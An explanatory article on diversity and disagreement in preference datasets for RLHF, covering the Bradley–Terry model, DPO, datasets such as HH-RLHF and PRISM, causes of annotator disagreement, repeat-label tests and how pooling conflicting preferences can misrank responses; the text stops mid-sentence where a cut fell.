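# Diversity in preference datasets: when it helps, and how dataset size limits what can be shown

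## What is a preference dataset, and what can be diverse in it?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a record of which response a person preferred. Developers use these datasets late in training, when a language model can already write fluent text, to bring its answers closer to what people want. The people who choose the preferred responses are called annotators. Many are crowdworkers, who find the task on an online platform. For specialised subjects, developers may hire experts, chosen for their professional knowledge.

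Annotators often disagree. One wants a short answer and another a full one, and no single response about abortion or immigration will please everybody. A developer can average out these differences or try to keep them, hoping the trained model will serve more people. Which works better depends on why the annotators disagree, the training method, and how many labels are available for training and testing the model.

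### From a label to a trained model

Each example in a preference dataset contains at least a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one was preferred, according to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024). The paper puts common dataset sizes at 10,000 to 300,000 examples. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the process of training models on such preferences.

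One of the most widely used datasets is Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers created it by chatting with a language model. At each turn, the worker wrote a message, saw two responses and chose one to continue the conversation. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness part, workers picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, also describes each data point as a prompt, a pair of responses and a crowdworker's label.

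Two decisions in this procedure affect how much disagreement the data can record. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so the labels reflect any differences in how workers understood those words. The interface also recorded how strongly a worker preferred the chosen response, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight, whether the preference was mild or firm.

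The developer next trains a reward model, which gives each response a score, and uses it to tune the language model. The language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The annotators' preferences affect the language model in this step only through the scores. To test how far the scores can be trusted, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They tuned a language model against the first reward model and checked it with the second. Their scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model gave higher scores than the second.

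### The Bradley–Terry model

Labels are choices and a reward model produces numbers, so the developer needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses to the same prompt. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each label the loss is

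loss = −ln P(chosen response over rejected response)

and the algorithm adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over the dataset. As an illustration, suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability 0.73. If the annotator does choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the algorithm makes a larger correction. Only the difference matters: scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction.

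*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which applies the same kind of loss directly to the language model instead of training a separate reward model. This works because the reward can be computed from an optimally tuned model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the formula, in which the reward equals a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability after tuning to its probability before, plus a term that cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt.

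Neither loss has a term for the annotator. The score depends only on the prompt and the response, so one person's label is interchangeable with another's. According to *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026), the standard methods also fix one strength of preference for all comparisons. The alternative is to give each user a separate reward function, as *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) does. This is much harder to learn, because the model must infer each person's preferences from that person's own comparisons, and in that paper's setting there are often only 5 to 15 per person.

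### Four kinds of diversity

Researchers call a preference dataset diverse for at least four reasons. Its annotators may differ in taste, values, background or expertise. Its prompts may cover many subjects and kinds of task. Its candidate responses may differ greatly, for instance because several language models wrote them. Or it may combine several source datasets, each collected in a different way.

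A preference dataset can have diverse prompts without having diverse annotators. Bai and colleagues wrote that they expected data diversity to be very valuable, and they selected workers largely for the sophistication and variation of their dialogues. The diversity they sought was in the prompts, and they got most of it from a couple of dozen people. UltraFeedback, another popular dataset, can cover many topics with no human annotators at all, because software produced both the responses and the rankings.

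A finding about one kind of diversity is therefore poor evidence about another. Shen and colleagues compared four source datasets on RewardBench, a standard set of tests for reward models, and found that training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, could give better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. This is a good reason to match the dataset to the task, but not to recruit more varied annotators, because the comparison did not isolate the effect of who the annotators were.

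The same study also measured how similar the two candidate responses in each pair were, and found many more similar pairs in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. Training only on the dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest reward model, which had 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more. Like the previous result, this one doesn't support conclusions about diversity among people.

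The dispute over whether diversity helps is mainly about diversity among annotators. But prompts and responses often vary along with the annotators, so a researcher can confuse the effects of varied prompts or responses with the effects of varied annotators.

### PRISM and HH-RLHF

Researchers often use PRISM to study differences between people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Each first filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model. Of these, 1,396 then held a total of 8,011 conversations, between five and six each on average.

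The researchers asked each participant for two conversations without guidance, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial in the participant's community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a number from 1 to 100, and then continued with the highest-rated model. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to the participant's survey responses.

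PRISM is diverse by the standards of the field, but less diverse than you would expect from the number of countries it covers. About 42% of the participants were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, 65% were white, and 99% of the text is in English. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same pair of responses. Kirk and colleagues did find clusters of near-identical prompts, and preferences differed within those clusters too. One cluster, around "Does God exist?", included seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

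Elsewhere in PRISM, the effects of people and prompts are hard to separate. Changing either the annotators or the subject can reorder the models. Palm-2 fell four places in the ranking when the researchers counted only participants in the United States, and zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations but poorly in unguided ones.

In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) note that one user can give a PRISM response a score of 85 and another can give it 40. Part of such a gap may be a real difference in preference, and part may come from people using the slider differently or carelessly. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that the scores are noisy and hard to compare between people.

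In HH-RLHF, by contrast, a few workers supplied most of the data. The comparisons that Bai and colleagues report add up to about 162,000, and roughly 20 workers, all in the United States, had supplied about 80% of the data when the team picked out its most productive contributors. Kirk and colleagues attribute more than 80% to the 28 workers whose demographic details Anthropic published. The public data do not identify who gave which label. The table sets both datasets beside Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two unnamed models; its figures come from Ryan and colleagues. The averages per person are illustrative calculations from the published totals.

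| Dataset | People | Judgements | Average per person | Information about the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 20 to 28 workers gave about 80% | about 162,000 comparisons | about 4,600 to 6,500 for these workers | none attached to the labels |
| PRISM | 1,396 | 68,371 rated responses | about 49 rated responses | pseudonymous identifier and survey |
| Chatbot Arena | 13,383 | 33,000 conversations | about 2.5 conversations | user identifier, no demographic details |

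Adding pairs to a dataset is usually easier than adding people, because existing participants can keep working. Anthropic kept its productive workers on, and each could add thousands of comparisons. Each new participant in PRISM had to be recruited and complete a consent form and a survey. Participants spent 70 minutes on average, paid at £9 an hour, and each produced five or six conversations. A public website attracts people cheaply, but most of them soon leave.

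Filtering can leave little data for studying individuals. Ryan and colleagues kept only users with at least five comparisons. They then kept only prompts on which tastes might plausibly differ and pairs on which several automated judges disagreed. This left 131 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383 users, with a median of seven pairs each, and 723 PRISM users, with a median of 22. PRISM's median is higher partly because Ryan and colleagues turned each set of ratings into every possible pair, so four rated responses give up to six pairs.

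HH-RLHF also doesn't identify its annotators, so nobody outside Anthropic can group its labels by person, fit a model to each annotator or find out which annotators differ consistently. Imai and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset of value-laden judgements. They treat HH-RLHF as the relatively homogeneous case because it has no demographic or subgroup annotations. That is a reasonable working assumption, but the lack of annotations does not show that the workers agreed. When Anthropic's researchers labelled some of the same comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. That figure alone does not show how much of the disagreement was stable and how much was noise.

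### Calibration error and standard error

The most common measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model picks the response that the annotator picked. Accuracy does not reflect how confident the model was. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It is calculated by grouping predictions with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, a model might be 80% confident on 100 pairs and right on 70 of them, and 60% confident on another 100 and right on 60. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the calibration error is 5 points, or 0.05.

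Calibration matters where annotators disagree. If 60 out of 100 annotators prefer A to B, a single prediction for everybody can match at most 60% of the labels. Models that predict A with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 have the same accuracy on that pair, but the first has a calibration error of zero and the second has an error of 0.39. The error carries over into training because the language model is tuned on the scores behind these probabilities. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

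However, a model can have a low calibration error even when many of its training labels are wrong. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback at random, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because the wrong labels pushed the model's probabilities towards 0.5. Accuracy stayed at 93% to 95% of its best value, depending on model size.

Any accuracy measured on a limited number of comparisons is also uncertain. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured figure and the one that an unlimited test would give, is

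standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of comparisons. The formula works for any percentage of this kind, including the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, which rests on about 320 comparisons. The standard error is sqrt(0.63 × 0.37 / 320), or 2.7 percentage points. Two standard errors either side give a range of roughly 58% to 68%. To halve that range the researchers would have needed four times as many comparisons.

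Test sets in this field vary widely in size. Ryan and colleagues report most of their accuracies with margins of about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.2 points on PRISM, which by the formula implies about ten times as many test comparisons in PRISM. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Several labels from one person are not independent, and neither are six pairs made from the same four ratings, so the real uncertainty in such data is usually larger than the formula gives.

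## How can useful disagreement be told from harmful disagreement?

When Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers gave different labels to the same comparison, they may have wanted different things from a language model, or one of them may have misread a response or guessed because the two seemed equally good. The label looks the same in each case. A model will serve some of its users badly if its developer treats real preferences as mistakes, and it will learn from errors and guesses if the developer treats those as preferences.

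Researchers often begin by separating stable disagreement from label noise. When the same people judge the same pair again, stable disagreement remains, while label noise changes because it comes from slips, inattention or guessing. This helps, but a person can make the same mistake every time, so not all stable disagreement is worth learning.

### Six reasons for disagreement

Some disagreements are about values. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response is a list of methods, and the other is an objection that physical discipline is not acceptable. People with different views about animals will prefer different responses, and collecting more labels won't make them agree. A model should learn that people are divided on such a question and, if it can adapt to its users, which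 users hold which view. The developer may still decide that the model should refuse certain requests, regardless of how many annotators would like an answer.

Other disagreements come from differences in knowledge. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, imagine two annotators checking the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The one with medical expertise marks it true every time, and the other marks it false every time. This disagreement is stable, but the model should learn only the informed answer. Averaging the two labels would be worse than using the first alone. (When both annotators are experts, it is harder to say whose label to use.)

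People who want the same thing can also disagree because a prompt is vague. One prompt in Zhang and colleagues' collection is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response describes itself as a server, and the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. Annotators choosing between them are mostly guessing what the user meant. The model should learn that the prompt has two readings, so it can ask which one the user meant or cover both.

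Differences in taste about style are not errors. Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and a user could reasonably prefer either length. If a model can tell users apart, it should learn which length each one prefers. Otherwise, a length in between may work best.

A model should not learn annotators' errors, such as misclicking, misreading a response or missing a false statement. Random errors mostly make a reward model less confident. Errors that many annotators share do more harm because they look like agreement.

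Finally, some annotators have no preference but answer anyway because the task requires it. These answers should not count as preferences. It would be useful to know that the annotator had no preference, but an interface that forces a choice can't record this.

### The aim and the learner

These judgments depend on what the developer is trying to build. In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve legitimate variation in labels as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), because it reflects the diversity of human values. They exclude errors, which they define as labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or misunderstood instructions. But they accept that some situations call for a single decision. A court must issue one binding ruling but can publish dissenting opinions beside it, and they suggest that an AI system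 could likewise give one answer and describe the views it did not adopt.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer short answers. A developer who wants one answer for everybody needs to know that percentage, and ideally how much each group would mind getting the other kind of answer, but not which annotators are in the 60%. A developer whose assistant adapts to each user does need to know which annotators prefer short answers, and the percentage is only a first guess about someone new.

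Whether disagreement is useful also depends on the training method. A pooled model, which learns from everybody's labels as if they came from one person, can represent the 60/40 split only as a small difference in score, about 0.41 under the Bradley–Terry model. A diversity-aware method can represent differences between annotators, but for it to learn individual preferences, the dataset must identify who gave each label and include enough labels from each person. Such a method can therefore use an annotator's stable taste for short answers in PRISM but not in HH-RLHF, where the labels are anonymous.

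### How common is each kind?

Zhang and colleagues studied two preference datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four annotators per pair chose one response or a tie and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers converted these scores into preferences, treating a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant.

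Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was significant. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They restored the high-disagreement examples that the original public release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

They then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and defined ten categories of causes, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

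| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
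| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. By their count, more than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt.

The shares depend heavily on the prompts. Safety's share is zero in HelpSteer2 but 16% in MultiPref, which includes prompts that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the examples, and it is easy to find a sensible explanation for a careless label. For example, most pairs of responses differ in length, so a researcher could nearly always cite length as a reason. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate,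 with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The study gives good evidence that annotators often have understandable reasons to disagree, but it can't show how many of them would give the same label again.

The second part of the study tested whether reward models can recognise divided pairs. The researchers trained models on each dataset and tested them on 500 other examples. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random divided pair as more divided than a random pair on which people agree. Guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Those trained on every annotator's label scored 0.438 and 0.489. Two much larger reward models, both released in 2024, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

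Models that predicted a range of scores for each response did better at detecting disagreement. One learned an average and a variance for each response, and reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Another predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5, and reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The first was also as accurate as the ordinary models at predicting which response people preferred. So a model can learn something about where people disagree without knowing who they are, although 0.65 is far from reliable detection.

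Automated evaluation can discourage models from asking for clarification, even when a vague prompt makes it appropriate. In WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, Zhang and colleagues found six cases where a tested model responded to a vague prompt by asking for clarification. The model that asked lost in five of them. Six cases are very few, but on a larger set of vague prompts, an automated judge also scored responses that asked a question lower (6.94 out of 10 on average) than answers that covered several interpretations (8.48).

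Some later work has tried to reduce disagreement instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improve substantially on all its benchmarks when people verify the training labels under a clear protocol. Yet trained annotators kept coming across ambiguous or subjective pairs, and found it hard to say which response was better. The two results are compatible. Clear standards help a model that gives each response one score, particularly when the benchmark contains clear-cut preferences. The improvement is weak evidence about a model meant to adapt to different people.

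### Labels with no preference behind them

None of the ten categories covers people who don't have a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the field has neglected this possibility. They cite Converse (1964), who found that people's answers to questions on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own answers to the same questions at another time. Many people apparently had no opinion but gave one when asked.

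Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference still contains some information. For example, an annotator who would choose A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on constructed preferences can be defensible, but they would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight.

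A check of annotator consistency used 683 cases in which the same PRISM participant had rated two identical or very similar exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. The 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were exactly the same were then classified: 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled preference. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

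The 57% figure describes 44 cases that were all inconsistent to begin with, so it does not show that 57% of PRISM's ratings are meaningless. The classification also relied on whether the content gave anyone a reason to care, which partly explains why every inconsistent rating of generic content was labeled a non-attitude. A person can also move a slider by 15 points without changing their mind about which of two responses is better.

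Their second dataset, PluriHarms, suggests that this inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out. In it, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When someone rated two wordings of the same prompt, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

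Some of that effect may come from the rating scale itself, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators in this way would improve a reward model. If consistent annotators hold different views from inconsistent ones, filtering will remove some real preferences along with the noise.

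### Several acceptable responses

A person may also prefer one response without minding much if the other is chosen. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark responses as acceptable or unacceptable instead of picking the best one. They used 107 prompts drawn from topics in Malaysian online discussions, with three responses to each. Three people judged the responses to each prompt, and they could accept all three responses or none.

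One example from the research is the date of Malaysia's independence, for which two answers can both be valid. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia itself was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A training method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard one of these dates.

For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three judges. This doesn't show that the judges agreed about which responses were acceptable, because chance could produce a similar result. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if each judge had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test.

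The individual judgements are more informative. Participants accepted more than one response in 225 of 321 cases (70%), and they had to justify each rating in writing. If they had been forced to choose one response, many of the resulting disagreements would have been between people who were content with either. Such a pair of responses can be mistaken for a contested pair, on which annotators hold stable opposite preferences. The difference matters to a developer who wants one model for everybody, because an answer that both sides accept removes the need to model individuals.

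### The repeat-label test

Asking the same person to judge the same pair twice separates stable disagreement from noise. As an illustration, take a pair on which 60% of labels favour A and 40% favour B. In one possible world everyone is undecided, and chooses A with probability 0.6 each time. The chance that a person gives the same label twice is

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52

Suppose 60% of annotators always choose A and 40% always choose B. Each annotator agrees with their own earlier label 100% of the time, while two different annotators agree 52% of the time on average. If every annotator instead chose A at random 60% of the time, both rates would be 52%. If each annotator labels the pair only once, the two cases can't be distinguished, however many annotators there are.

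Real annotators will usually fall somewhere in between. If the second group slip and choose the wrong response 10% of the time, they agree with themselves 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and with each other about 51% of the time. In general, if p is a person's probability of choosing A, then

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × (variance of p between people)

A gap of zero means everybody has the same probability and all the disagreement is noise. A larger gap means people differ in a lasting way.

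Two theoretical papers reach similar conclusions in more general settings. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about annotators, no method in a broad class can reliably recover how much users' preferences vary, even with unlimited data. The class includes the standard way of fitting a Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that anonymous choices between two responses cannot distinguish stable differences from other sources of disagreement, and that better estimation won't help. It considers collecting additional data by having the same annotator label repeatedly or by letting annotators abstain. Letting them abstain would address the problem of people who have no preference.

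A study of hate speech shows how hard it is to tell useful disagreement from harmful disagreement when nobody labels the same item twice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, analysed HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on almost half of the training posts. In 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, they disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. The researchers think that people draw the line between the two in different places.

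They support this with the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. In 58% of comparisons between two people who labelled one of these 405 posts differently, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This makes it less likely that someone had misread the post, but a person can read a post carefully and still be undecided. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators per post they can't separate real differences in threshold from noise, and that a 2–1 split could mean one person made a mistake. In the 60/40 illustration, three annotators would split 2–1 in 72% of cases, whether or not their preferences were stable.

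The researchers also trained a model with a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. It was right on 54.5% of disputed posts, compared with 57.9% for a model trained on majority votes. The researchers averaged the 106 outputs to make each prediction, and they point out that this can cancel out the individual differences the model had learned. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that those differences were not worth learning.

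### Patterns across many pairs

Repeat labels are rare in preference datasets, but a developer who knows who gave each label can look for consistent patterns in each person's choices. Suppose each person judges 20 pairs in which one response is short and the other long. If everyone chooses the short one with probability 0.6, most people will choose it between 8 and 16 times. If 60% of people always want short answers and 40% always want long ones, each person will choose the short one either 20 times or never. This method works only if the pairs differ in the same respect and the developer thinks to look for that difference.

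*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) applied this idea to seven people who compared pairs of written pieces, giving an overall preference and also judging the pieces on separate qualities. Different people's overall choices followed different qualities, such as narrative clarity or emotional immediacy. For six of the seven, the best-matching quality agreed with their overall choices at a kappa of 0.47 to 0.83, which random answers would not produce. All seven agreed on some pairs where one piece was clearly better. But someone who likes a piece overall may rate it higher on every quality, so the match is weaker evidence of a lasting taste than a repeat label would be.

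When researchers have had people judge the same items twice, in tasks other than preference labelling, people have generally agreed with themselves more than with each other. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators judged some of the same images again after five months. The correlation between their old and new scores was 0.788, significantly higher than the correlation between different people. It was still well below 1, so some of the variation between people came from their own inconsistency.

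*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were. Different people agreed only modestly about overall similarity (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.373, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but each person's ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. Both precautions would also be useful for preference labels, because the delay makes it harder to remember the first answer and the reversal exposes people who always choose the response on the left.

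### Stable mistakes

Asking an annotator to label the same item again can't show whether a stable answer is a good one. The annotator in the vitamin D example would pass this test, and so would two people who understand the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. They recommend rewriting the instructions in such cases, since personalisation is the right remedy only when people really want different things.

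Researchers can find stable mistakes by asking annotators to explain their labels and then review the explanations later. *VariErr NLI* (2024) does this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote an explanation for each label. Two months later they reviewed the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The review uncovered many errors that had looked like ordinary variation. But items still had an average of 1.5 different labels when the researchers kept only those that annotators still endorsed in their own work, and 1.28 when they kept only those that passed review by the other annotators.

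Natural language inference has clearer rules than most judgments of which response is better, so a preference dataset might well retain more variation after such a review. The four annotators also differed systematically. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that their pairwise kappa was only 0.31 to 0.41 and that they used the three labels in different proportions.

Chew and colleagues used the same data to estimate how much of the error came from the items and how much from the annotators. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, differences between items were the largest source, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, compared with 0.30 for annotators. The main problem therefore seemed to be difficult items. When they counted a label as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it, the figure for items fell to 0.05 and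 the figure for annotators rose to 1.19. The main problem then seemed to be that some annotators stood by their labels much more often than others. The second pair of numbers is rough because there were only four annotators, but the reversal is large.

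## What happens when differing preferences are pooled in one model?

Standard training gives each response one score, learned from everybody's labels. When people hold stable opposite preferences, that score depends much more on how many people are on each side than on how strongly they feel. A pooled model can therefore rank two responses in the reverse order of people's average scores, and collecting more labels doesn't correct the mistake.

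### The averaging problem

As an illustration, suppose that 60% of people score response A above response B by 2 points, and the other 40% score B above A by 4 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone in the larger group chooses A with probability 0.881, and someone in the smaller group chooses A with probability 0.018. If the developer samples annotators at random, the share of labels that favour A will be about

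0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.54

A pooled model fits this share by scoring A above B by 0.14. But the average difference in people's own scores is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

so on average B is better by 0.4.

The rankings differ because the logistic function flattens out as preferences get stronger. Someone with a 2-point preference chooses their favourite 88% of the time, and doubling the preference to 4 points raises this only to 98%. Even if the smaller group preferred B by 40 points, A would still receive 53% of the labels.

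Pooling doesn't always cause this error. If both groups had 2-point preferences, A would have the higher average score as well as the most labels. Pooling also works when preferences are weak, because the logistic function is nearly straight around zero. With differences of 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 2 and 4, A would win only 49% of the labels and the pooled model would correctly rank B first.

More data makes the original error more likely. With 100 labels from different people, A would come out ahead about three times in four, rising to about 99% of the time with 1,000 labels.

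### Comparing scores between people

The claim that B is better assumes that one person's 4 points can be weighed against another person's 2. In the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference describes how consistently someone chooses, which may not match how strongly they feel. Careful annotators may choose consistently even when the responses hardly matter to them, and distraction can make people inconsistent on subjects they care about. Anyone who rejects comparing score differences between people can defend A as the majority's choice.

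*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* supports the average with an argument about what choices can reveal. Choices depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score in one group would leave all its labels unchanged. A rule for combining the groups' scores should therefore give the same ranking after such a change. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores (plus a constant) has this property. The average is the weighted sum that gives everybody equal weight. Ranking responses by the score of the least satisfied group lacks this property, because adding 100 to one group's scores can change which group is least satisfied.

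This argument deals with where each person's scale starts, but the size of a point on that scale still depends on the assumed model of choice. The researchers also describe which rule to use as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

### What pooled training ranks first

With more than two responses, the mix of responses in the dataset also affects the ranking. The researchers prove that with unlimited data, the reward implied by DPO ranks responses by Borda count, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset. The same reasoning applies to a separately trained reward model.

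One of their examples involves summaries of three lengths. There are three groups of equal size:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but DPO ranks it first because it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each other summary. So a middle length is not always the best compromise when a model can't tell its users apart.

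In another example, two equal groups judge three responses. One group scores A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average. DPO also ranks B above A if C makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and A and B share the rest equally, but it ranks A above B if C makes up 4%. The groups' preferences are the same in both cases, but A beats C more often than B does, so A benefits when C appears in more comparisons. Developers often generate candidate responses with several language models, so their choice of models could affect the ranking in the same way.

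Pooling can also hide a small group's serious objection. Suppose 90% of people prefer one response by half a point, and the other 10% find it offensive and score it 10.5 points below the alternative. About 56% of labels will favour the offensive response, even though the alternative scores 0.6 points higher on average.

To see whether such reversals occur outside invented examples, the researchers estimated scores for the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). Because the surveys asked for opinions and the researchers had to assume a model of choice to turn the answers into scores, the 20% is a poor estimate of how often pooling changes the ranking in a preference dataset. But it suggests that the problem doesn't depend on carefully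 chosen numbers.

### Recovering the average

No training method can reliably recover the average ranking from anonymous labels alone. For example, the 60/40 population produces the same share of labels for A as a population in which everybody prefers A by 0.14 points, even though its average preference is for B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves the general result for any continuous model of choice with at least two groups and two responses.

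Even a little information about annotators helps. If the dataset links each label to another label from the same person, a developer can estimate how much preferences vary and correct the DPO loss. The corrected loss replaces the usual probability of choosing A with

P(A over B) ≈ σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × V

where σ is the logistic function, σ″ is its second derivative (a measure of how sharply it bends), m is the average score difference, and V is the variance of that difference between people. In the 60/40 illustration, m is −0.4 and V is 8.64. Without the correction, an average of −0.4 would imply that 40% of labels favour A. With it, the formula gives 61%, compared with the true 54%. The correction overshoots because the two groups are so far apart, but it allows for the possibility that most labels favour A while the average favours B.

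The researchers tested this in a small simulation with three groups that each preferred a different position on a circle. Ordinary DPO favoured the middle group's position. Corrected DPO moved towards the positions preferred by the two outer groups, where the average score was highest, and moved further when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theoretical recommendation.

Suppose instead that a member of every group labels every pair. The researchers show that a consistent loss then exists, meaning one that leads to the right model as the data grow. It uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. This works because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote depend on the sum of the score differences:

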